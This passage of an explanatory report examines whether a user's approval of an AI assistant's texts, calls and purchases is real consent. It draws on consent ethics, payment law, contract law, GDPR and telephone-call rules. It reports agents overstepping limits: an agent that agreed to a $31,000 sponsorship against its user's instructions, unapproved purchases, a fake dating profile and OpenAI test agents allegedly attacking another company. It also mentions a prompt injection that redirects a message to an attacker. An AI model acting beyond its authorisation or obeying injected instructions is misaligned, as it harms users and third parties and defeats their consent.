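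An exact match also doesn't protect people who are deceived about what they are approving. Someone who believes a caller is from their bank may approve a transfer to a fraudster even with the correct amount and payee on the screen. New EU rules would make banks refund victims of such calls under certain conditions. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved the rules on December 1 and that the final vote is due on December 14. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that they would apply 18 to 21 months after publication. Even for payments, where the link between approval and content is strict, lawmakers seem to accept that an approval doesn't always settle who should bear the loss.

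The EU Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes a customer of a Polish bank who typed her login details into a fake website and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled on October 15 that a bank must first refund an unauthorised payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them. The bank can try to recover the money afterwards, but it must prove the gross negligence. A text can't be refunded, but the burden of proof is a useful comparison because the maker of an assistant, like a bank, usually holds the best records. Google's reply in South Korea, that the user "may have" selected "Yes", would not meet that standard.

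### The case for broad delegation

The four conditions may be too strict for people who use an assistant because they don't want to think about every message. A manager can tell a secretary to decline this week's invitations and never see the letters, and nobody would call those letters unauthorised. Faden and Beauchamp accept that people can authorise broadly, within general guidelines, as well as narrowly. They allow that a patient could, in an unusual case, authorise a doctor to make all decisions about treatment. If that can be informed consent, so can telling an assistant to handle the messages about a keyboard.

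Requiring an approval for each message could also disrespect the user's choice. Some ethicists Eyal discusses regard informed consent as a patient's right, not a duty, so patients may waive it. When the risk is small, little formality is necessary. A nurse doesn't need to explain at length the remote dangers of a clean needle to a patient who holds out an arm for a blood test. Most texts are closer in risk to a blood test than to surgery.

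Asking every time also takes away much of the benefit of having an assistant. People review requests less carefully as they pile up, as Anthropic's testers did, so a maker that demanded more approvals might get less real consent.

Another argument concerns fairness to the maker. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, a 2011 article in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, challenges the view that consent is valid because it is an autonomous authorisation. Eyal describes several philosophers who think consent is valid if people are treated fairly and given a real opportunity to understand. By that standard, a user who taps "Send" on a clear message without reading it had that opportunity, and has little reason to complain that the maker ignored their wishes.

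### What a reasonable user would expect

These arguments show that one approval can validly cover many messages, including some the user never reads, but not that it covers every message the software can send. To find the limits, it helps to ask what a reasonable user would expect the delegation to include. Medical law has a similar standard, under which doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant.

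The manager would expect the secretary to choose the wording of each refusal and perhaps suggest another date, but not to tell a host that the manager was seriously ill, or to resign the manager's seat on a charity's board because the charity's invitation was in the same pile. Faden and Beauchamp write that a person who authorises something may bear all the responsibility for the consequences, but they assume that whoever carries it out acts responsibly and without negligence.

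Someone who gives an assistant access to SMS during set-up would expect it to send the texts they ask for, but not to send a fictional character's resignation letter to their landlord. Someone who allows it to answer buyers would expect it to describe the keyboard for sale, but not to claim that the seller is at home when he is out. Someone who asks it to tell their family about flight delays has probably let it choose the wording and timing, but not what to say about the reason for the trip.

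Users' expectations also depend on what the maker has told them. A company that advertises "complete control of every action", as Google does, can't easily argue later that its customers meant to hand over control.

Reasonable users will disagree about whether a permission covers some messages. An assistant's maker could measure this by showing a few hundred people a proposed permission and 50 messages the assistant might send under it. If 95% expect the permission to cover a message, asking again probably wastes users' time, but if only 40% do, the assistant should ask. Some users will want stricter limits than most, and if one says "never text my boss," the assistant should follow that instruction whatever other users expect.

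The argument from fair opportunity is strongest when the request was clear. A maker that showed the full message and recipient, then waited for a tap, has probably met its responsibility, and a user who didn't look deserves some of the blame. But who is responsible is a separate question from what the user wanted. If most people don't read such requests, the tap is still weak evidence that the user wanted to send the message.

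The argument does little to defend a maker whose question was ambiguous, because a user who thought "Shall I send it to Mr Park?" was about the plot had no fair opportunity to refuse. Eyal also notes that doctors who discover a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again. Likewise, if a user replies "Why would you send that?", the misunderstanding is obvious and the assistant should hold the text.

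### Designs and their costs

No single design easily meets all four conditions, and some are meant instead to limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

| Design | What it contributes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A card outside the chat with the recipient's full name and number and the whole text | Makes clear that the message is real, who will get it and what it says | Takes time to read and works poorly by voice |
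| A button marked "Send text now" instead of a typed or spoken yes | Ordinary conversation can't trigger it, and the label makes clear that sending is immediate | Needs a free hand and can be tapped by accident |
| A draft that the user sends from the messaging app | Can meet all four conditions if the user reads it | Gives up hands-free use and automatic messages |
| A short delay with an undo button | Gives the user a chance to reverse a mistaken approval | Delays urgent texts and helps only if the user notices |
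| A list of approved contacts | Keeps unreviewed messages away from everyone else | Doesn't check the words |
| Limits by time or task | Keeps a delegation close to what the user had in mind | The user has to set them, and software has to recognise the task |

Waiting ten seconds before sending each text adds up to less than a minute a day for someone who sends five. The delay is also safer than trying to recall a sent text, because nothing has left the phone yet. But a ten-second delay doesn't help the many people who put the phone away as soon as they approve a message.

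A list of approved contacts, whom the assistant can text without asking, can greatly reduce the number of confirmation requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has 300 contacts and approves the ten who receive 90% of their texts. At five texts a day, the assistant would need to ask about once every two days. If it picked a wrong recipient at random, there would be about a 97% chance that the person was not on the list and it would ask first. Real errors are less random because software tends to confuse similar names, and the list would not catch a mix-up between Mina and Minna if both were on it. A list also wouldn't have protected Chris Boyd's wife, because he would surely have approved her as a contact.

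The payment regulation lets banks skip strong authentication for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list, but the customer must pass strong authentication to add anyone to that list. Under a similar rule for assistants, the model could not approve a contact by itself. Banks may also skip strong authentication for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, which resemble a daily "Leaving work now" text to a partner.

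Banks may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30 each, but only until the payments total €100 or number five in a row, depending on which limit the bank applies. A similar limit of five unapproved texts in a row would have interrupted the flood from Boyd's agent almost at once. It would occasionally interrupt a wanted conversation too, but the user could continue it with one tap.

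Another exemption covers payments that the bank's own analysis rates as low-risk. To use it, the bank must keep its fraud rate for that type of payment at or below a reference rate, and an auditor must review its method and figures at least once a year. An assistant's maker could earn the right to ask users for confirmation less often in the same way, by measuring how many unintended messages its product sends and letting an outsider check the figures.

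Drivers and people who can't easily use a touchscreen need a way to approve a message without pressing a button. An assistant could read out the recipient and the whole message, then ask the user to say "Send to Mina Kim" instead of "yes". People seldom say that phrase by accident, so it comes closer to showing a deliberate choice, although speech recognition can still fail. This would take a few seconds longer, and users might find it tiresome to listen to a long message.

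### Siri's settings and Apple's guidance

Siri's "Automatically Send Messages" setting turns off the confirmation step for texts. In iOS 27, it is under Settings, Siri and Responses. The options vary with the version of Siri, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

The setting dates from iOS 16. MacRumors' *automate messages sent with siri* explains that confirming every message can be a nuisance in a long conversation when the user can't get to the phone to type. Letting Siri send without confirmation is one of the easier delegations to defend, because the user dictates each message and names the recipient. If Siri hears them correctly, they already know nearly everything a confirmation would contain.

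If an assistant doesn't show or read back a message before sending it, the user has no chance to correct it. In *Turn off automatic send*, a post on Apple's user forum, mads158 (2024) described a woman whose texts had begun to go out "whether she's ready or not", though Siri often misinterpreted her words. Previously, she could hear each text and change it. Another user replied with instructions for turning off the automatic send setting. It isn't clear whether that setting was the cause or, if so, how it came to be on. But if it was on without her knowledge, Siri was sending texts under a standing permission she had never knowingly given.

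The trade-off is harder for the extra switches Rees describes for headphones, cars and home devices. Confirming a message is most inconvenient in these situations, but the user is also least likely to see a mistake on the screen. A short delay after Siri reads the message aloud would keep most of the convenience and still let the user say "stop".

For actions in other companies' apps, Apple makes confirmation depend on risk. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a June session for developers, explains that each type of action Siri can take through its standard categories has a built-in risk rating based on its effects. Actions that delete things, send data out or change shared content are rated as riskier. Before an action runs, the system combines this rating with the current state of the device. If the combined risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user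 declines.

Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools can add a check that runs before every tool call. If the user doesn't confirm, the check raises an error and the tool call fails. Apple recommends such fixed checks as a baseline because developers can audit them more easily than a model's judgement. Such a check could have enforced Summer Yue's instruction to ask first.

The session is about outside attackers. In one of its examples, a hidden instruction redirects a message meant for the user's mother to the attacker. A confirmation card showing the real recipient would help there too. But Apple leaves the content of the check to the developer, whose code could reliably block the tool until the user approves, yet show only "Continue?", which doesn't give the user enough information for informed consent.

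Apple's *requestConfirmation()* tells developers to ask before doing anything "destructive or unsafe", and Swiftjective-C's *Confirmation and Result Interactive Snippets* describes cards Apple provides that show an action's details and require a decision before it continues. Developers shouldn't assume that Siri will always ask on their behalf. An Apple engineer wrote in *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, and that developers can add their own confirmation request.

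The word "confirmed" in a log is not always evidence that the user approved a message. In Apple's older framework for messaging apps, for example, the step named *confirm(intent:completion:)* checks that the app can send the message, and a log might record that check as "confirmed".

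## Who answers in law for a message the user did not intend

No court appears to have decided a case about an assistant that texted or called someone its user didn't want to contact, so makers have probably never had to defend a logged confirmation in court. Most of the rules that would apply are older than these assistants, and which ones apply depends on the message. A text that accepts an offer can create a contract, and one that mentions a friend's illness can breach the friend's privacy. A call in a synthetic voice can be illegal even if the user wanted it.

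Many unintended messages do none of these things. The declaration that Gemini sent in South Korea was embarrassing, but it did not make a purchase or create a legal obligation for anyone.

### A contract the user didn't want

Every American state except New York has adopted a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the act, a program can make a contract for someone who never saw the terms. According to the official comments, such a program is a tool, and the general rule is that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

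Section 10 contains an exception for mistakes. A person can undo the effect of an error if all of these are true:

- The person made the error while dealing with the other party's automated system.
- That system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the person promptly reported it and said that they didn't intend to be bound.
- The person took reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or to destroy it if the other party asked.
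- The person had not used it or benefited from it.

Suppose someone wants one box of printer paper but types 11, and the shop's website takes the order without a review page. If they write to the shop as soon as they notice and send the boxes back unopened, they don't have to pay. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale, but the right doesn't apply if the site has a confirmation screen, because the customer then has a chance to correct the order. The act doesn't require the customer to have read the screen.

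The exception fits badly when the agent is the user's own. If the user asks an assistant for one box and it orders 11, the user hasn't made an error. The comments treat a mistake by the software as a system error and leave it to other law. The shop may also have shown a review page, which the assistant clicked through in half a second. Section 10 doesn't specify whether a review page that no person saw counts as an opportunity to correct the order.

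The user could argue that the assistant is really Google's or Meta's system, and that the error happened while the user was dealing with it. This argument probably fails too, because the user is trying to get out of a contract with the shop, and the assistant wasn't acting for the shop.

The remaining option is the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes lets a person escape a contract if the other side had reason to know about the error. A shop might well question an order for 11,000 boxes of paper from a private address, but it has no reason to question an order for 11.

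### The $31,000 sponsorship

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. While he slept, the agent found people connected with the event, texted them and had a long conversation with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had secured a place, but against Heyneman's instructions it had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he couldn't pay.

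Section 10 would not have helped him even if American law had governed the deal, because his own agent made the mistake and the other party was a person, not an automated system.

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for lawmakers. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't avoid this attribution just because the result was unexpected.

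Article 8, which is optional, limits that rule. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

| | Section 10 of the US act | Article 8 of the Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose mistake it covers | A person's, made with the other side's software | Unexpected actions by the user's own software |
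| What the other side must have known | Nothing | That the user didn't expect the action, or enough that it should have realised |
| Effect of a confirmation screen | Removes the right | Not addressed, but an action the user approved is harder to call unexpected |
| Can a contract exclude it? | No | Yes |
| The Davos sponsorship | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the businessman should have known |

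Heyneman has a reasonable case on the first half of Article 8. According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the user, had they known, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. A founder who can't afford a sponsorship would presumably have refused. But the test is what he could reasonably have expected, and someone who sends an agent to bargain overnight might expect it to discuss money. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

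The second half is harder because nothing in the article indicates that the businessman knew that he was texting with software or that Heyneman had ruled out paying. If the messages read like those of a keen founder, he had no reason to doubt them.

Users could improve their legal position by having the agent end each message with a line such as "I'm an AI assistant and can't agree to payments." Anyone who then accepted a payment from the agent would have trouble claiming not to know that it lacked authority. Lee suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending them.

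The dispute doesn't seem to have reached a court. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid about $4,600 just to attend.

Smaller purchases raise the same difficulty. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a writer who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen and had them delivered for $31 without his approval, but to the shop this was an ordinary order.

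### Private information about other people

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the wishes of the person the data is about, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. So a user's approval of the text "Mina can't come, she's having chemotherapy" is not Mina's consent.

Only the user sees a confirmation step, but a single message may involve three people's data. It contains the user's name and number, perhaps the user's plans, and the recipient's number. It may also discuss someone who is not part of the conversation and has no way of knowing about it.

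A company can lawfully use personal data without the person's consent if it has another legal basis, such as a contract with the person or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Nobody needs a friend's permission, for example, to write that she's running late. The rules for health data are stricter, and a company generally needs explicit consent or one of a short list of other grounds.

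The GDPR often won't apply to the user, because it exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. A text to a sister about Mina's treatment would normally be exempt, whether or not an assistant wrote it.

The GDPR's exemption for private activities doesn't cover work, so a manager whose AI assistant texts an employee's diagnosis to a client can't use it. It also doesn't cover companies that provide the means for other people's private activities. Google and Meta therefore have duties under the GDPR, including a duty to protect data against unauthorised disclosure, even when their users have none.

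Publishing to the world also falls outside the exemption. The EU Court of Justice held in 2003 that a Swedish church volunteer was not engaged in a household activity when she put information about her colleagues on an open web page. This could matter for agents that post online as well as send texts. According to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, an OpenClaw agent made a fake dating profile with a real person's photos. The person in the photos had not consented, regardless of what the agent's owner had approved.

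It is less clear who is responsible for the disclosure of personal data in an unintended text. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data. A user who dictates a message decides why, but when an assistant sends a message nobody requested, its maker can less easily claim that it was only carrying out the user's wishes. No court seems to have tested this argument in a case involving an assistant.

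People can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss, but they have to show that a breach of the regulation caused the harm. The agent's maker could reply that it took reasonable precautions and that the user approved the text. The quality of the confirmation step would then become part of the case.

### Calls in an artificial voice

In the United States, an AI call may require the consent of the person who receives it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this covers AI-generated voices. According to JD Supra's summary, the FCC reasoned that the voice is artificial because "a person is not speaking" the words, and that software that can hold a conversation is not exempt. The restriction also applies when a human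 operator controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech (2024).

The law requires the called party's prior express consent, with exceptions such as emergencies. The user's approval of the call is therefore no defence if Grok Bot rings the wrong Mina on her mobile. If she sues and wins, the statute provides $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

Regulators and courts have mostly used the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) against companies that make calls in bulk, but its wording doesn't require bulk. It covers "any telephone call to any residential telephone line", as quoted in Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), and has a similar rule for mobile numbers. The FCC seems to read the act as covering individuals too. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would exempt people with speech or hearing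 disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls, an exemption they would hardly need if the act didn't cover calls made for one person.

Whether a call needs consent depends heavily on the type of phone line. An ordinary restaurant landline is neither residential nor mobile, so a call to book a table there generally doesn't need the restaurant's consent. This may be one reason Google and Meta began with businesses. But a hairdresser or plumber may use a mobile as a business number, and the agent can't always tell. Calling friends and family, which Google is exploring, would mean calling mostly mobiles. The FCC has long treated people who knowingly give out their number as agreeing to calls on it, which would help when the agent calls a friend but not when it calls a wrong number.

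FCC rules also require an artificial-voice call to begin by identifying who is responsible for it. The 2024 proposal would also have required the call to disclose that the voice is AI-generated, but the FCC doesn't appear to have adopted it.

The rule on artificial voices does not cover unwanted calls in which a person speaks live. When Gemini dials a number and the user does the talking, the voice is the user's own. Human contractors also spoke live on some of Muse's calls.

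#### Who made the call

The act applies to whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call, which could be the user, the maker of the agent or both. In a 2015 order on apps that texted invitations to their users' contacts, the FCC looked at how much the user had decided. TextMe sent invitations only after the user had chosen the recipients and pressed a button, so the FCC treated the user as the sender. Glide automatically texted everyone in the user's contacts unless the user stopped it, so the FCC treated the company as the sender.

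By that reasoning, the maker would be responsible for an agent's calls unless the user had really approved each one, in which case the user would be responsible. A maker therefore has a legal reason to add a confirmation step even if the step does little to prevent unwanted calls.

#### Whether the ruling still holds

The FCC hasn't withdrawn the 2024 ruling, but it now has less authority. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the act. The National Consumer Law Center expects this uncertainty to weaken both callers' defences and claims against them. The law firm Troutman expects disputes over whether AI voices are "artificial" and over who makes a call.

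On February 26, 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent for telemarketing calls and held that spoken consent is enough, according to Womble Bond Dickinson. A judge could also reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices, though that ruling is one of the agency's safer readings because it follows the plain meaning of "artificial."

The act mostly doesn't cover unintended texts. Its rule on artificial voices can't apply to them. Its rule on automatic dialling covers equipment that generates numbers at random or in sequence, but an assistant takes a number from the user's contacts. Kelley Drye describes a 2026 decision in which a Florida federal court went further and held that texts are not "telephone calls" under the act's do-not-call provisions.

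### What the makers' terms say

Google, Meta and Cursor put much of the responsibility on the user. OpenClaw's licence offers the software "as is" and excludes liability for damages. Claw Times reports that when a user asked for a refund over the agent's errors, Peter Steinberger offered to return the full price, although the software was free.

Terms that make users responsible for an agent's mistakes can shift losses from the maker to the user, but they can't take away the rights of a recipient who never agreed to them. They are also poor evidence that the user wanted a particular message, because a company that writes such terms has accepted that the agent will make mistakes.

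Companies have had less success blaming the software. In a 2024 case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and ruled for the customer (Vonk, 2026, *When your agent promises something that is not true*). Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

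A recipient could cite the Air Canada ruling and make the same argument against a user. But the airline chose its chatbot, put it on its own website and could have tested what it told customers. Someone who uses Gemini on a phone has far less control over the assistant. The ruling also doesn't settle how to divide a loss between the user and Google.

Consumer law limits these terms more in Europe than in the United States. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that wrongly put the burden of proof on the consumer. A clause making the maker's log conclusive proof of approval would be at serious risk of being found unfair.

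The EU's Digital Content Directive also requires a digital service to be as good as consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. It can cover free services if the company collects personal data beyond what it needs to provide them. So a promise of "complete control of every action" could count against Google in a European court, despite a warning on a help page. Under the directive, though, the consumer can demand only a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract, and a lower price is worth nothing on a free app. The directive leaves damages to national law.

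A new EU product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It provides compensation for injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not for embarrassment. If a commercial AI agent deleted someone's personal emails, that person might have a claim, but probably not if the agent texted the emails to the wrong person.

South Korea's law on standard terms voids clauses that exclude a company's liability for intentional or grossly negligent acts. US courts enforce many limits on liability but can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims regardless of the terms.

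### Whether any law requires the question

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, a week before Asia Business Daily reported the complaint about Gemini. The act requires companies to tell users that a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. It also requires human oversight for "high-impact" AI in areas such as medical care, hiring and loans, but that category doesn't include a general assistant that texts people. The act doesn't require an assistant to ask before sending a message, so Google apparently chose to add the confirmation step it cited.

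The European rules are similar. Vonk notes that since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make clear when a person is dealing with an AI system, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The disclosure rule could help a restaurant that gets a call from an agent, but it doesn't protect a user whose agent called the wrong restaurant.

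*AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the US federal government had issued no rules on purchases by agents as of late August. A 40-member industry body oversees the standard that agents use to pay. In January, Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents that recommends human approval at significant points, such as before actions that can't be undone. The framework is for organisations, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

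A legal duty to ask users for confirmation might not help much. A maker could comply with a box that reads "Continue?" and then defend itself by citing both its compliance with the law and the user's tap.

### What a recorded approval is worth

In American contract law, a tap can count as a signature, but only if the person intended to sign. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also makes the effect of a signature depend on the context and surrounding circumstances. A novelist who typed "yes" to a question about a character could use both rules to dispute a contract that the assistant accepted because of that answer. The earlier conversation would be evidence of what the "yes" meant.

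European payment law is more explicit. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that someone used a card or a banking app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The GDPR similarly requires a company that relies on consent to be able to show that the person gave it. No equivalent rule exists for ordinary texts, but a judge could readily use these two for comparison.

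Better records would help both sides show who did what, but somebody would still have to decide who bears the loss. Google's payment protocol for agents keeps a record of what each participant saw, which can be used in a dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this is little help to a user whose agent bought something they never approved.

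The closest court cases so far address other questions. The Busan case over 103 emails was a criminal prosecution. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California is suing OpenAI over 700 of its agents that allegedly attacked another company, Hugging Face. Those were OpenAI's own test agents, so it cannot point to a user's approval.

Few users are likely to sue over a stray text, because it rarely costs them enough to justify a lawyer and they start without the main evidence. People in the EU can request that evidence under the GDPR, which entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally free and within a month. This should include their conversation with an assistant and any log linked to their account. South Korea's privacy law also gives people a right of access. But a company can hand over only what it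 has kept, which may not include the conversation if the user had turned off activity saving.
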